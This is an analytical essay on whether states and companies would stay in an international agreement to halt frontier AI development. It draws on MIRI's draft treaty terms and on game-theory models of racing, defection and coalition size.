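# Keeping States and Companies in an Agreement to Halt AI Development

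## What a halt on AI development would ask of its members

A halt on AI development, also called a pause, moratorium or ban, is a temporary or indefinite agreement to stop making AI systems more capable than existing ones. It would apply to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. A small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models. States would be the parties to the agreement, and each would have to restrain the companies and laboratories on its territory. Since no higher authority could force states to comply, a halt would last only while they preferred joining and complying to staying out, cheating or leaving.

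Building a frontier model takes specialised chips, data centres to house them, people with rare skills, and algorithms by which the model learns from data. Training requires a vast number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), and more operations generally yield a more capable model. The chips come through a narrow supply chain. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. A data centre with 100,000 top-end chips is hard to hide because of its size and power use, but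 a cluster of fewer than a hundred may be quite hard to find. The leading companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical staff, of whom some hundreds are critical to frontier work.

Algorithms are harder to restrict. The number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. If that trend continued, in a little over four years a training run of 10²² operations would produce a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁴ operations today, and a limit on computing alone would gradually become less effective.

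### The case for a halt and the case against

The main argument for stopping concerns artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A model's behaviour comes from training rather than from code written line by line, and nobody can yet reliably read a model's goals from its internal numbers or set them by hand. Scher and colleagues infer that companies are on course to build ASI before anyone knows how to make it safe, and they argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify stopping. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of researchers from top AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. These answers are opinions about an unprecedented event, which limits their weight as evidence. Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, argued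 in Persuasion in June 2026 that stopping is urgent because, as algorithms improve and chips shrink, the resources needed for superintelligence may within a few years become too small for anyone to monitor.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, opposes a halt, though he too wants a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that not building it would deprive humanity of such benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not develop the technology first, the benefits are great, and he believes that safe development is possible. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His commercial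 interest is a reason to treat his arguments with caution, but it does not refute them. His first objection, however, assumes that a halt would not bind authoritarian states. If China were verifiably part of the halt, that objection would lose most of its force, while the other two would stand. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt has drawbacks, including forgone benefits, the loss of the American lead, leaks of sensitive information through inspection, and losses to industry and financial markets.

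The two camps nearly agree that stopping alone would be futile. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcement elsewhere, they estimate that the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Amodei, in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

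### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025, MIRI's technical governance team published a draft agreement to halt AI development, the most complete so far. Its fifteen articles show what membership would involve. A conference version with the same title, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), appeared in July 2026.

Article I obliges each party neither to develop ASI nor to let anyone in its jurisdiction do so, and to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against others who try. Article II defines the terms, and under its definitions unauthorised development beyond the draft's limits counts as an attempt to build ASI, so an accuser need not prove intent.

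Article IV sets compute thresholds, which limit the number of operations (FLOP) that may be used in training. Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train freely. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must submit its code and data in advance, use only approved techniques, and obtain written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Above 10²⁴, training is illegal, apart from special exemptions for uses such as medicine. Existing models may receive no more than 10²³ FLOP of further training. The 10²⁴ ceiling is deliberately low; DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

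Articles V to VII deal with hardware. Parties would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared facilities and to hand over a register of them, to be updated at least every 90 days. The 16-chip limit follows from the thresholds. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a cluster small enough to stay off the register is too slow for a forbidden run to be practical. Private owners could keep their chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre and check what they compute there, using cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared work. Where inspectors could not check, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

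Articles VIII and IX restrict research, because a limit on computing would otherwise fail in the way described above. The restrictions apply to research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread over many small sites, and more efficient AI chips, but not to narrow applications such as medical diagnosis. Each party would need a domestic agency that can impose penalties, and inspectors could interview researchers. The restriction on research is probably the most intrusive demand in the draft, and the draft openly expresses dislike of it.

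Article III creates an Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China and decides by consensus, and a Coalition Technical Body, which carries out inspections and proposes technical changes. In an emergency, the Body's director-general may change thresholds immediately, for a period of thirty days. Under Article X, the parties pool intelligence, protect whistleblowers and may request a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected site within 24 hours. This needs the Council's consensus, so either founding power could block an inspection of itself. The draft relies here on each country's intelligence services to watch the other. The remaining articles, as MIRI's *Summary* outlines them, cover disputes (XI), protective actions up to targeted military force (XII), tests of new models to keep the thresholds current (XIII), amendments and a review every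 three years (XIV), and withdrawal on twelve months' notice (XV).

Scher and colleagues believed that the scheme would be technically sufficient "if implemented today". That claim is at least arguable for 2025, but it is weaker now. The draft focuses on training because it was not obvious in August 2025 that running existing models could advance AI research much. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, from December 2026, reports that AI systems are beginning to contribute to research on their successors. A halt that began now would therefore also have to control the use of existing models, which Scher and colleagues describe as more invasive.

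### Whether any halt exists

As of early December 2026, no halt on frontier AI development is in force between states, and no government is bound to join one. The closest the United States and China have recently come is a much narrower agreement between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, made in November, that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement records that agreement, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, a report by the American state broadcaster VOA. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, while Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. A planned US–China channel for warning of AI incidents was not yet operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi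 meeting* (2026). Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model, announced on 30 November, was the company's own decision and binds nobody else. Everything that follows about how a halt would hold together is therefore based on argument and the record of other treaties.

### Joining, complying and defecting

A state that signs a treaty declares that it means to join. Ratification, usually by a vote of the legislature, makes it a party, and the obligations bind it once the treaty enters into force. Years can pass between signing and entry into force. The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I, which cut their strategic nuclear arsenals, in 1991, and it took effect in 1994. To comply, a government must also make its own citizens and companies obey. After ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States needed a further law, passed in 1998, to make its industry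 comply.

A government can comply with a treaty without being a party to it, and a party can violate it. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), yet it declares itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Iran is a party, but it enriched uranium without declaring it, and the agency learned of this partly through intelligence from other members. Taiwan's example is relevant to a halt on AI development because most advanced AI chips are made there.

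A member can defect from the halt by withdrawing openly, violating it openly or violating it secretly. North Korea withdrew from the NPT and went on to build nuclear weapons. A government that stayed in the halt but announced a training run above the ceiling would be violating it openly. Iran's undeclared enrichment was a secret violation. Inspectors and satellites help only against secret violations. Scher and colleagues point out that against open ones, the other members need export controls, sanctions or stronger means. The draft lets chips remain in use so that people can run today's AI, and it acknowledges the worry that a state which withdrew could therefore move fast. If the members had dismantled their chips and chip factories, such a state might need a decade or more to rebuild them.

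### What outsiders can do to members

A holdout, a state that could join but stays outside, can do the most damage by building superintelligence itself. In a post on non-member states, MIRI's governance team argues that a single such project could nullify the caution of every member. A partial halt even has the perverse effect of slowing the careful but not the reckless. If members discovered that a holdout was racing to build superintelligence and doubted that they could stop it, those with their own chips might abandon the halt and race too.

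Holdouts can harm a halt even without such a project. Members could secretly carry on forbidden research in a holdout's territory, and that possibility alone creates suspicion. Offshore computing is already a concern. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent advanced chips. A holdout can also hire researchers away from member states, and because so few people are critical to frontier work, losing a handful would matter. It can also improve algorithms and hardware until smaller, less visible clusters are enough for dangerous training, although MIRI's team expects that to take a state short of chips many years.

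Commercial competition from holdout states undermines the halt more slowly, but perhaps does more damage. Companies in those states bear no compliance costs and can sell AI services more cheaply, and their models may become more capable than any available in member states. Companies in states still considering membership then have a reason to lobby against it. Finally, members must pay to monitor even harmless outsiders. This expense is highest at the start, when there are few members and many outsiders to watch, and it is hardest to bear for small countries with little intelligence capacity of their own.

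Denying chips to outsiders would do much against a rival project and rather little against the loss of researchers or the spread of methods.

### Free-riding, the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Three simple models from it show why a state might defect from the agreement or stay out of it. The numbers below are illustrative, and higher is better.

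Free-riding means enjoying the safety that others' restraint provides without sharing in the restraint. Suppose there are ten states, and each one that restrains itself gives all ten, including itself, 1 unit of safety but gives up 3 units of other benefits. The table shows what one state receives.

| | No other state restrains | All nine others restrain |
|---|---|---|
| It restrains | −2 | 7 |
| It stays out | 0 | 9 |

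Each of the ten countries always gains 2 more by staying out, although all ten would prefer universal restraint (7 each) to none (0 each). This model fits a country that has no prospect of building frontier AI and would like others to pay for the inspections. It fits a capable developer poorly, because a single project can destroy everyone's safety from superintelligence, no matter how many other states hold back.

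For two capable rivals the prisoner's dilemma is the standard model. Each cell gives A's result, then B's.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (4 against 3) or races (1 against 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Promising to hold back doesn't change this, because each would break the promise even if certain that the other would keep it.

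In the assurance game, also called a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, and racing if the other races.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Mutual restraint now holds once it is in place, but doubt can prevent it. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B restraining. Restraint is then worth 4*p* to A, and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so A restrains only if *p* exceeds one half. If being left behind is a disaster, worth −4 instead of 0, *p* must exceed five sixths. Wagman (2026) states the same condition in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*: restraint is rational only with sufficient confidence that the other side is also constrained.

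Which table fits depends on what governments believe about the technology. Miotti holds that it is in no country's interest for anyone, itself included, to build superintelligence. A government that agreed with him would have no reason to race while a rival held back. Trump calls the technology "almost completely good", and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, describes an American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Public statements may not reflect what governments actually want, but Trump's and Bessent's sound more like the prisoner's dilemma.

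A treaty can change the payoffs, however. If a state faces a penalty of 2 for racing while its rival holds back, its payoff in the prisoner's dilemma falls from 4 to 2, less than the 3 it would get by also holding back. The game then becomes an assurance game, in which each side must judge whether it can trust the other to hold back.

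## Which members would gain by defecting

The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game above give both rivals the same payoffs. Real rivals differ in how far along they are in AI development, how much they fear a catastrophe, and how satisfied they are with the status quo. A coalition therefore has to estimate each member's temptation to defect separately, by comparing what that member can expect if it stays with what it can expect if it races while the others hold back.

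*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives an explicit method for working out which members would gain by defecting. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, whose 2025 statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence. However, the paper includes the full algebra, which holds up when checked.

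### A leader and a laggard

The model has two states, a leader and a laggard, and each chooses once between pausing and racing. The capability gap, Δ, sums up the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth, and is 0 when the two are level. When uncertainty, σ, is small, the state ahead almost always reaches superintelligence first, but as σ grows the odds move closer to even. If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), and the laggard wins otherwise.

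A state that develops the AI system first and keeps it under control gets a payoff of 1. If its rival does so instead, the state gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so at *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing. If the winner loses control, both states get −*C*, so at *C* = 2 the catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The chance that the winner keeps control is *s*. Roussel and colleagues set *s* at 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, basing the 15 percent risk of losing control loosely on surveys of AI researchers.

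Racing buys speed. Against a pausing rival, it changes the odds exactly as if the racer had moved a further 0.15 ahead, a boost that enters the formulas as *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ. Let *P* be a state's own chance of winning when both make the same choice. By racing against a pausing rival it wins more often, but 15 percent of its wins turn into catastrophes, and each of those costs it the prize of 1 as well as *C*. It does at least as well by pausing when

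*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

If the rival races, pausing protects a state much less, because the rival may win and then lose control. The condition becomes

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

Both thresholds fall as *P* rises, because a state with good prospects under restraint can prefer it even with little fear of catastrophe. The table gives the value of *C* at which each state starts to pause when *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1 (so *B* = 1.5).

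| Gap | Leader, if laggard pauses | Laggard, if leader pauses | Leader, if laggard races | Laggard, if leader races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 8.86 | 8.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 2.79 | 4.31 | 13.42 |
| 0.2 | any | 3.56 | 1.35 | 16.38 |

Roussel and colleagues sort the results into four "worlds" according to which outcomes are stable, meaning that neither state gains if it alone changes its choice. In Safe Harmony, the only stable outcome is that both states pause, and in Preemption, it is that both race. In Trust, both of these outcomes are stable, as in the assurance game. In Subversion, the stable outcome is that the leader pauses and the laggard races.

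At a gap of 0.1, the two states are in Preemption when *C* is below 2.79, in Trust from 2.79 to 4.31, and in Safe Harmony above that. Subversion occurs only when the gap exceeds about 0.13. At a gap of 0.2, it occurs for every *C* from 1.35 to 3.56, because a leader that far ahead prefers caution even when the laggard is racing. The paper describes the temptation to sprint as greatest when states are neck and neck, but with these values, its formulas place the peak at a small gap. Preemption extends up to *C* = 1.59 at exact parity and 3.10 at a gap of 0.13.

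### Why the laggard cracks first

Take a gap of 0.1 and let both states believe that *C* = 2. Each cell gives the leader's expected result, then the laggard's.

| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.19, 0.34 |
| Leader races | 0.51, −0.20 | 0.32, −0.07 |

The laggard gains 0.07 by racing while the leader pauses, and it would race whatever the leader did. The leader would not race against a pausing laggard, but against a racing one it gets 0.32 by racing and only 0.19 by pausing. So both race, and both do worse than if they had paused, the leader by 0.41 and the laggard by 0.34. Only the laggard has the incentives of a prisoner's dilemma, but that is enough to make the halt fail. An inducement worth slightly more than 0.07 to the laggard would have kept both in the halt.

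A threshold shows whether a state would defect but not how much it would gain. At a gap of 0.5 the laggard's threshold is higher still, at 4.14, but its chances are so poor that at *C* = 2 it would gain less than 0.01 by racing alone. States far behind are easily tempted to defect, but a small inducement should be enough to keep them in the agreement.

The result is sensitive to *W* and σ. If losing safely is tolerable, with *W* at 0.7 instead of 1, the laggard's threshold at a gap of 0.1 drops from 2.79 to 1.65. If σ instead doubles to 0.2, the threshold drops to 1.19, because a racer's extra speed then gives it less advantage. In either case, a laggard that believed *C* was 2 would pause alongside the leader.

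There is little experimental evidence on this point. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind drove players towards unsafe development in a repeated game. Unsafe development yielded more than safe development in every round, whatever the other player did, but players who chose it accumulated risk. Two players who were always safe could expect 59 each, and two who were always unsafe could expect 68 before allowing for that risk, so mutual safety gave a higher expected payoff once the maximum risk passed about 13 percent. The risk in the game fell only on the player who took it, whereas an uncontrolled superintelligence would harm everyone. The finding supports the claim that the state behind is more likely to defect, though an idealised game is weak evidence about governments.

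### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Much of the argument over whether a halt is feasible is about which game the rivals are in. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, models a race to AGI, meaning AI that can substitute for human thought on most or all economically or militarily relevant tasks. Two equal countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that accelerates alone improves its chance, and its gain is that improvement multiplied by the difference between the prizes for first and second place. It must weigh this gain against a cost *c*, which both countries bear if either accelerates.

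Suppose first place is worth 10, second place is worth 2, and accelerating alone raises the chance of coming first from 50 to 75 percent. The expected gain from accelerating alone is then 2. The result is a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is 1, which is less than the gain, and an assurance game if *c* is 3, which is more. The report therefore derives both games, despite its title.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race is a trust dilemma, starting from the premises of those who want to race. These advocates assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If so, a rival would have reason to attack or sabotage the project before it was finished. A system able to overpower every army would also endanger its maker if it escaped control, and whoever controlled it could overturn their own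 country's constitution, which the project was meant to defend. Each state should therefore prefer that nobody build it.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the choice with payoffs of 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, which is why they think verification could be far from perfect and still suffice. But 0 is too mild a payoff for the state left behind. As they point out, a state that puts survival first ranks being at a rival's mercy among the worst possible outcomes. If that outcome is worth −10, the state needs to be 58 percent confident that its rival will hold back.

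Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start with a prisoner's dilemma in which each state gets 3 if both show restraint, 2 if both race, 4 if it races alone and 0 if it is left behind. They lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because rivals can steal models, copy methods or sabotage data centres, so coming first may not bring domination. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is technically correct, because racing and restraint now both give 3 against a restrained rival. But against a racing rival, racing still gives 1 and restraint 0, so a state with any doubt about its rival would race. The argument needs another reason for restraint to break the tie, and they look for one in deterrence and the further benefits of cooperation.

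*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, presents the simplest version. If nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes, and the value is 0. A state that builds it alone either wins or destroys everyone. Restraint is stable when the probability of doom exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the size of the loss from doom. This threshold is 50 percent if *D* equals *W*, 10 percent if *D* is nine times *W*, and 1 percent if *D* is ninety-nine times *W*. How bad it would be to lose the race does not affect the threshold, but it does affect how much trust a state needs before it will hold back.

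The dispute over which game describes the race is therefore about how governments weigh the danger against the prize. In the models of Roussel and colleagues, of Abraham and colleagues and of the forum post, racing is the only stable outcome when the danger is small, and mutual restraint becomes stable when the danger is large enough. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), similarly finds that adding cumulative existential and systemic risks to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

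The models differ, however, in how one country's defection affects the others. Abraham and colleagues assume that the full danger of haste arises as soon as one country accelerates, so the other has no reason to stay careful. Roussel and colleagues assume that the danger depends on how careful the winner was, so a leader with a large enough lead would keep holding back after a laggard defected. If Roussel and colleagues are right, a violation by a distant laggard need not lead everyone else to leave the halt.

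### What a halt would freeze

In Roussel and colleagues' model, someone always wins. A "pause" there means development with full precautions, and when two states with a gap of 0.1 between them both pause, the leader still ends up with safe superintelligence 73 percent of the time. RAND's baseline pace also ends in AGI. Nobody would win while a real halt lasted, which changes who is tempted to leave the agreement.

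*W* is still 1, and *v* is the value a state places on its present position, on a scale where a safe win is 1 and a loss is 0. A state that broke such a halt and met no response would be certain to win but would run a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, so its expected value would be 0.85 − 0.15*C*, or 0.55 when *C* is 2. A state that values its present position at 0.75 would then stay, while one that values it at 0.25 would leave unless *C* were at least 4. In this calculation, a state's contentment with the present balance of power replaces the capability gap. The figures overstate the temptation to defect, since other members would respond once they noticed.

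Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, allow for that response. They study agreements that rely on tamper-resistant processors attached to AI chips, and they assume that detection of a violation sets off an open race. The present balance is worth 1 to each side, and defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0. Staying is better than defecting if

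(value of winning) × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × (defector's chance of winning) < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, a state gains by defecting only if its chance of winning is above 74 percent. If winning is worth 2, the required chance falls to about 56 percent, slightly better than even. Aarne and Petrie also state that no odds of winning justify defection once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1 divided by the value of winning. But their own inequality puts that limit at 1 minus this fraction. When winning is worth 1.5, the limit is therefore one third instead of two thirds, so the agreement is somewhat more stable than they say.

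In this case the leader is the one reluctant to join. With an 80 percent chance of winning, it expects a payoff of 1.08 from racing and 1 from the agreement, so it would join only if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17 percent or if the laggard offered concessions. The model probably understates the temptation to race, because it treats conquest by a rival as no better than extinction. Aarne and Petrie concede that states would prefer conquest to extinction.

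The two models give different results for the laggard because they assume different kinds of halt. A short halt, after which development resumes in the same order, preserves the leader's advantage and leaves the laggard with poor prospects. An indefinite halt denies the leader a victory it thought likely and spares the laggard a probable defeat. The drafters' choice of length and terms for resumption therefore helps determine which of the two has more reason to defect.

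### Unequal beliefs and repeated choices

Roussel and colleagues, like Abraham and colleagues, assume that the rivals agree on *C*, how bad a catastrophe would be. If they disagree, one unworried government is enough to defeat the halt in both of the following cases, however worried the other is. At a gap of 0.1, if the leader puts *C* at 5 and the laggard puts it at 2, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races past it. If the leader instead puts *C* at 0.3 and the laggard puts it at 5, the leader races. The laggard races too, because it would pause alone only if it put *C* above 13.

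Both models also begin with a single choice, whereas governments would face the decision every month. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to repeated rounds, each with some chance that AGI arrives, and countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress until it does. Suppose the temptation to accelerate is 1 after subtracting *c*. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, restraint holds as long as careful development earns 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone would. At a 50 percent chance, it must earn 1 more per round. Restraint can therefore hold in a prisoner's dilemma while AGI seems remote, but it weakens as AGI gets closer. This result depends on careful development earning more in the meantime, which is far from obvious when customers buy faster models.

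Repeated rounds also let countries punish each other for accelerating. If each country would respond to a single acceleration by accelerating in every later round, and AGI is unlikely enough in any given round, restraint requires only that countries do better per round when both are careful than when both accelerate. This works only if each country can tell what the other is doing. More capable states would probably make restraint harder, as Roussel and colleagues expect.

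### Where real states stand

None of these models includes a state that makes chips but builds no frontier AI, or one that does neither. Placing real states in them therefore requires inference, and a state's place could change with a new government or a new algorithm.

The United States leads in AI, apparently by a year or less. It would gain little by racing against a compliant China during a short halt that preserved this lead, but it would give up the most of any member in an indefinite halt. The MIRI draft would leave American chips in use, so the easiest way for the United States to defect would be to withdraw openly and quickly resume training. A change of president could lead to this even if the payoffs stayed the same. Roussel and colleagues note that elections every four years can favour decisions that go against a country's long-term interest.

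China, the close rival, would be the laggard in the worked example if a halt locked in the American lead, and its best opportunity would be to run a secret project while American laboratories were idle. It might be more content than the United States with an indefinite halt. China's intentions are uncertain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 review by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, which found that neither rhetoric nor investment supported the view that China was racing to AGI. That evidence is more than a year old, and even if China was not racing in 2025, it may still have been catching up by other means.

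Taiwan and the Netherlands are the main chip-supply states. Katzke and Futerman list chip factories among the resources that a superintelligence project would need, but a factory alone does not make a state a contender. A chip-supply state would be tempted to defect by selling, because a halt would cut demand from its biggest buyers and a holdout trying to build a cluster would pay well for what members no longer ordered. The state would gain revenue but have no prospect of winning, and it would share fully in the danger it helped to create. It is worth compensating because its defection would harm the other members far more than it would profit the state.

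Most states have few advanced chips and almost no chance of winning a race, so the free-riding table fits them better than any race model. Outside the halt, they would save the cost of inspections and could earn something by hosting foreign data centres or displaced researchers. They have almost no reason to attempt a forbidden training run today. That could change as algorithms improve, which might turn some of them into laggards with a small but real chance of winning.

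### The case that governments will race anyway

The sceptics' best argument is compatible with the mathematics. Because *C* stands for what leaders believe, a government that rates the danger low or the prize high will race, however bad the real danger is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the American AI Action Plan of 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title, and Trump's praise of the technology suggests a very low *C*. If American leaders put *C* below 0.39, the United States would race in the worked example even if China had verifiably stopped.

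Doubts about the 15 percent risk support the sceptics' case. If a government thinks racing carries only a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, the threshold for the laggard at a gap of 0.1 against a pausing rival rises from 2.79 to 4.75. Even that is too low, because the model uses a single number for both the danger of racing and the speed it buys, so making the race safer also makes it slower. If racing were only 5 percent dangerous but bought the same speed as before, the threshold would be 10.36, meaning that a government would have to regard the catastrophe as more than ten times as bad as winning is good.

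Leaders may also value superintelligence more than an analyst would. A reader commenting on *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* observed that building it quickly could let an individual decision-maker live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. A leader who thought this way would give less weight to a danger to the whole population, because no treaty could match that personal reward.

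Roussel and colleagues reply that perceptions of the danger are rising. They cite the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which drew over 30,000 signatures, the declaration that twenty-eight countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the safety institutes that governments founded afterwards. These steps show concern, but signing a declaration requires very little of a government, and none of them stopped anyone from training a model. Public opinion is perhaps better evidence of where policy could go. According to the forum post, 63 percent of Americans told Pew in February 2026 that AI was advancing too quickly, and 2 percent said too slowly. Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited.

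Even a government that takes extinction seriously may race to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that is close to building it and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. The government also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and considers that just as disastrous as losing control. It races because the first risk is smaller. An agreement could reverse the decision by lowering the chance that China builds superintelligence to less than 10 percent. But a government that put its own risk of losing control at 2 percent would demand an agreement that lowered that chance to less than 2 percent.

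## How the number of members affects stability

The race models in the last section have two players, but a halt would have more. Since the early 1990s, economists have studied how many members an environmental treaty can keep when no higher authority can enforce it. They usually find that it can keep a handful, unless there is little to gain from cooperating. Whether this applies to AI depends on how much one state's absence harms the rest.

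### Internal and external stability

Economists took their test of stability from the theory of cartels. Let *M*(*n*) be what each member receives when a treaty has *n* members, and *O*(*n*) what each outsider receives. Internal stability means that no member would do better by leaving:

*M*(*n*) ≥ *O*(*n* − 1).

External stability means that no outsider would do better by joining:

*O*(*n*) ≥ *M*(*n* + 1).

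A treaty can hold at size *n* only if it meets both conditions. In *Participation Games and international environmental agreements*, Karp and Simon (2012) combine them into one quantity, the joiner's gain, *M*(*n*) − *O*(*n* − 1). A treaty is stable at the size where the last state to join gained or broke even and the next one would lose.

The test assumes that a state considering leaving expects the others to stay, though they may do less once it has left. The test also doesn't measure whether the treaty achieves anything, since a treaty with no obligations would keep all its members.

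### The linear model

The simplest model generalizes the earlier free-riding example to *N* identical states. A state that exercises restraint loses *c* and gives every state a benefit of *b*, where *b* is less than *c* but *Nb* is greater than *c*. Members jointly choose what is best for the group, while each outsider acts in its own interest and never exercises restraint.

When there are *n* members, each one that restrains itself brings the group a total benefit of *nb* and gives up *c*, so members restrain themselves only if *n* is at least *c*/*b*. Let *n*\* be the smallest whole number at or above *c*/*b*. If a state leaves a coalition of this size, too few members remain for restraint to be worthwhile, so they stop, and the state that left gets 0 instead of *n*\**b* − *c*, which is never less than 0. An outsider that joins gains only *b* from its own restraint and gives up *c*, so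 it would rather stay out. Any larger coalition is unstable because a member can leave, save *c* and lose only *b* while the others continue. The stable size is therefore *n*\*.

With 20 states, *c* = 10 and *b* = 3, *c*/*b* is 3.33 and the stable size is four. Each of the four members gets 4 × 3 − 10 = 2, and each of the sixteen outsiders gets 12. A fifth state would get only 5 by joining, so it stays out. If all twenty joined, each would get 50. If the value of restraint doubles, so that *b* = 6, the stable size falls to two.

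| Benefit *b* | Stable size | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Each gets if all 20 restrain | Total achieved | Total possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 20 | 0.4 | – | 0.4 | 8 | 8 |
| 1.05 | 10 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 11 | 110 | 220 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 50 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 110 | 220 | 2,200 |

Full membership is stable only in the top row, where cooperation is barely worthwhile. When restraint is very valuable, it is worthwhile for members even if only a few join, and everyone else can benefit without restraining themselves.

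The economist Scott Barrett developed this finding. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) concluded from two models that such treaties can do little when many countries share the resource. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) gave a proof for a slightly more general linear model. In one of his examples, all 150 countries can sustain cooperation, but each gives up 149 to receive 150.

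The gain from cooperation can be small even when the danger is large. Barrett points to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals and that nearly every country has joined. Each industrial country stood to gain so much from a ban that it would have wanted one even if it acted alone, so the treaty added little among them. The hard tasks were bringing in poorer countries and stopping production from moving to non-members. A government that feared superintelligence enough to hold back whatever its rivals did would be in the same position as those industrial countries.

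In theory, the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain restraint among any number of patient states, as it can between two rivals. Barrett objects that the members could renegotiate after a violation and would usually want to. Suppose the agreed penalty is that the offender must restrain itself alone for one period while the others do not. With *c* = 10 and *b* = 3, each of the others gets 3 during the penalty. If they forgave the offender at once, each would get 50 in a coalition of twenty and 5 in a coalition of five, so they would forgive. In a coalition of four, each would get only 2 by forgiving, so they would carry out the penalty, and the limit is again four members.

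He also concludes that any penalty big enough to keep states from leaving is big enough to keep them from cheating, because the worst thing a cheating member can do is what it would do as an outsider. This conclusion suits AI less well, because his model assumes that everyone can see what everyone does. A state that secretly trained a forbidden model would escape the penalty for as long as the training stayed hidden, so a halt could have full membership and still fail.

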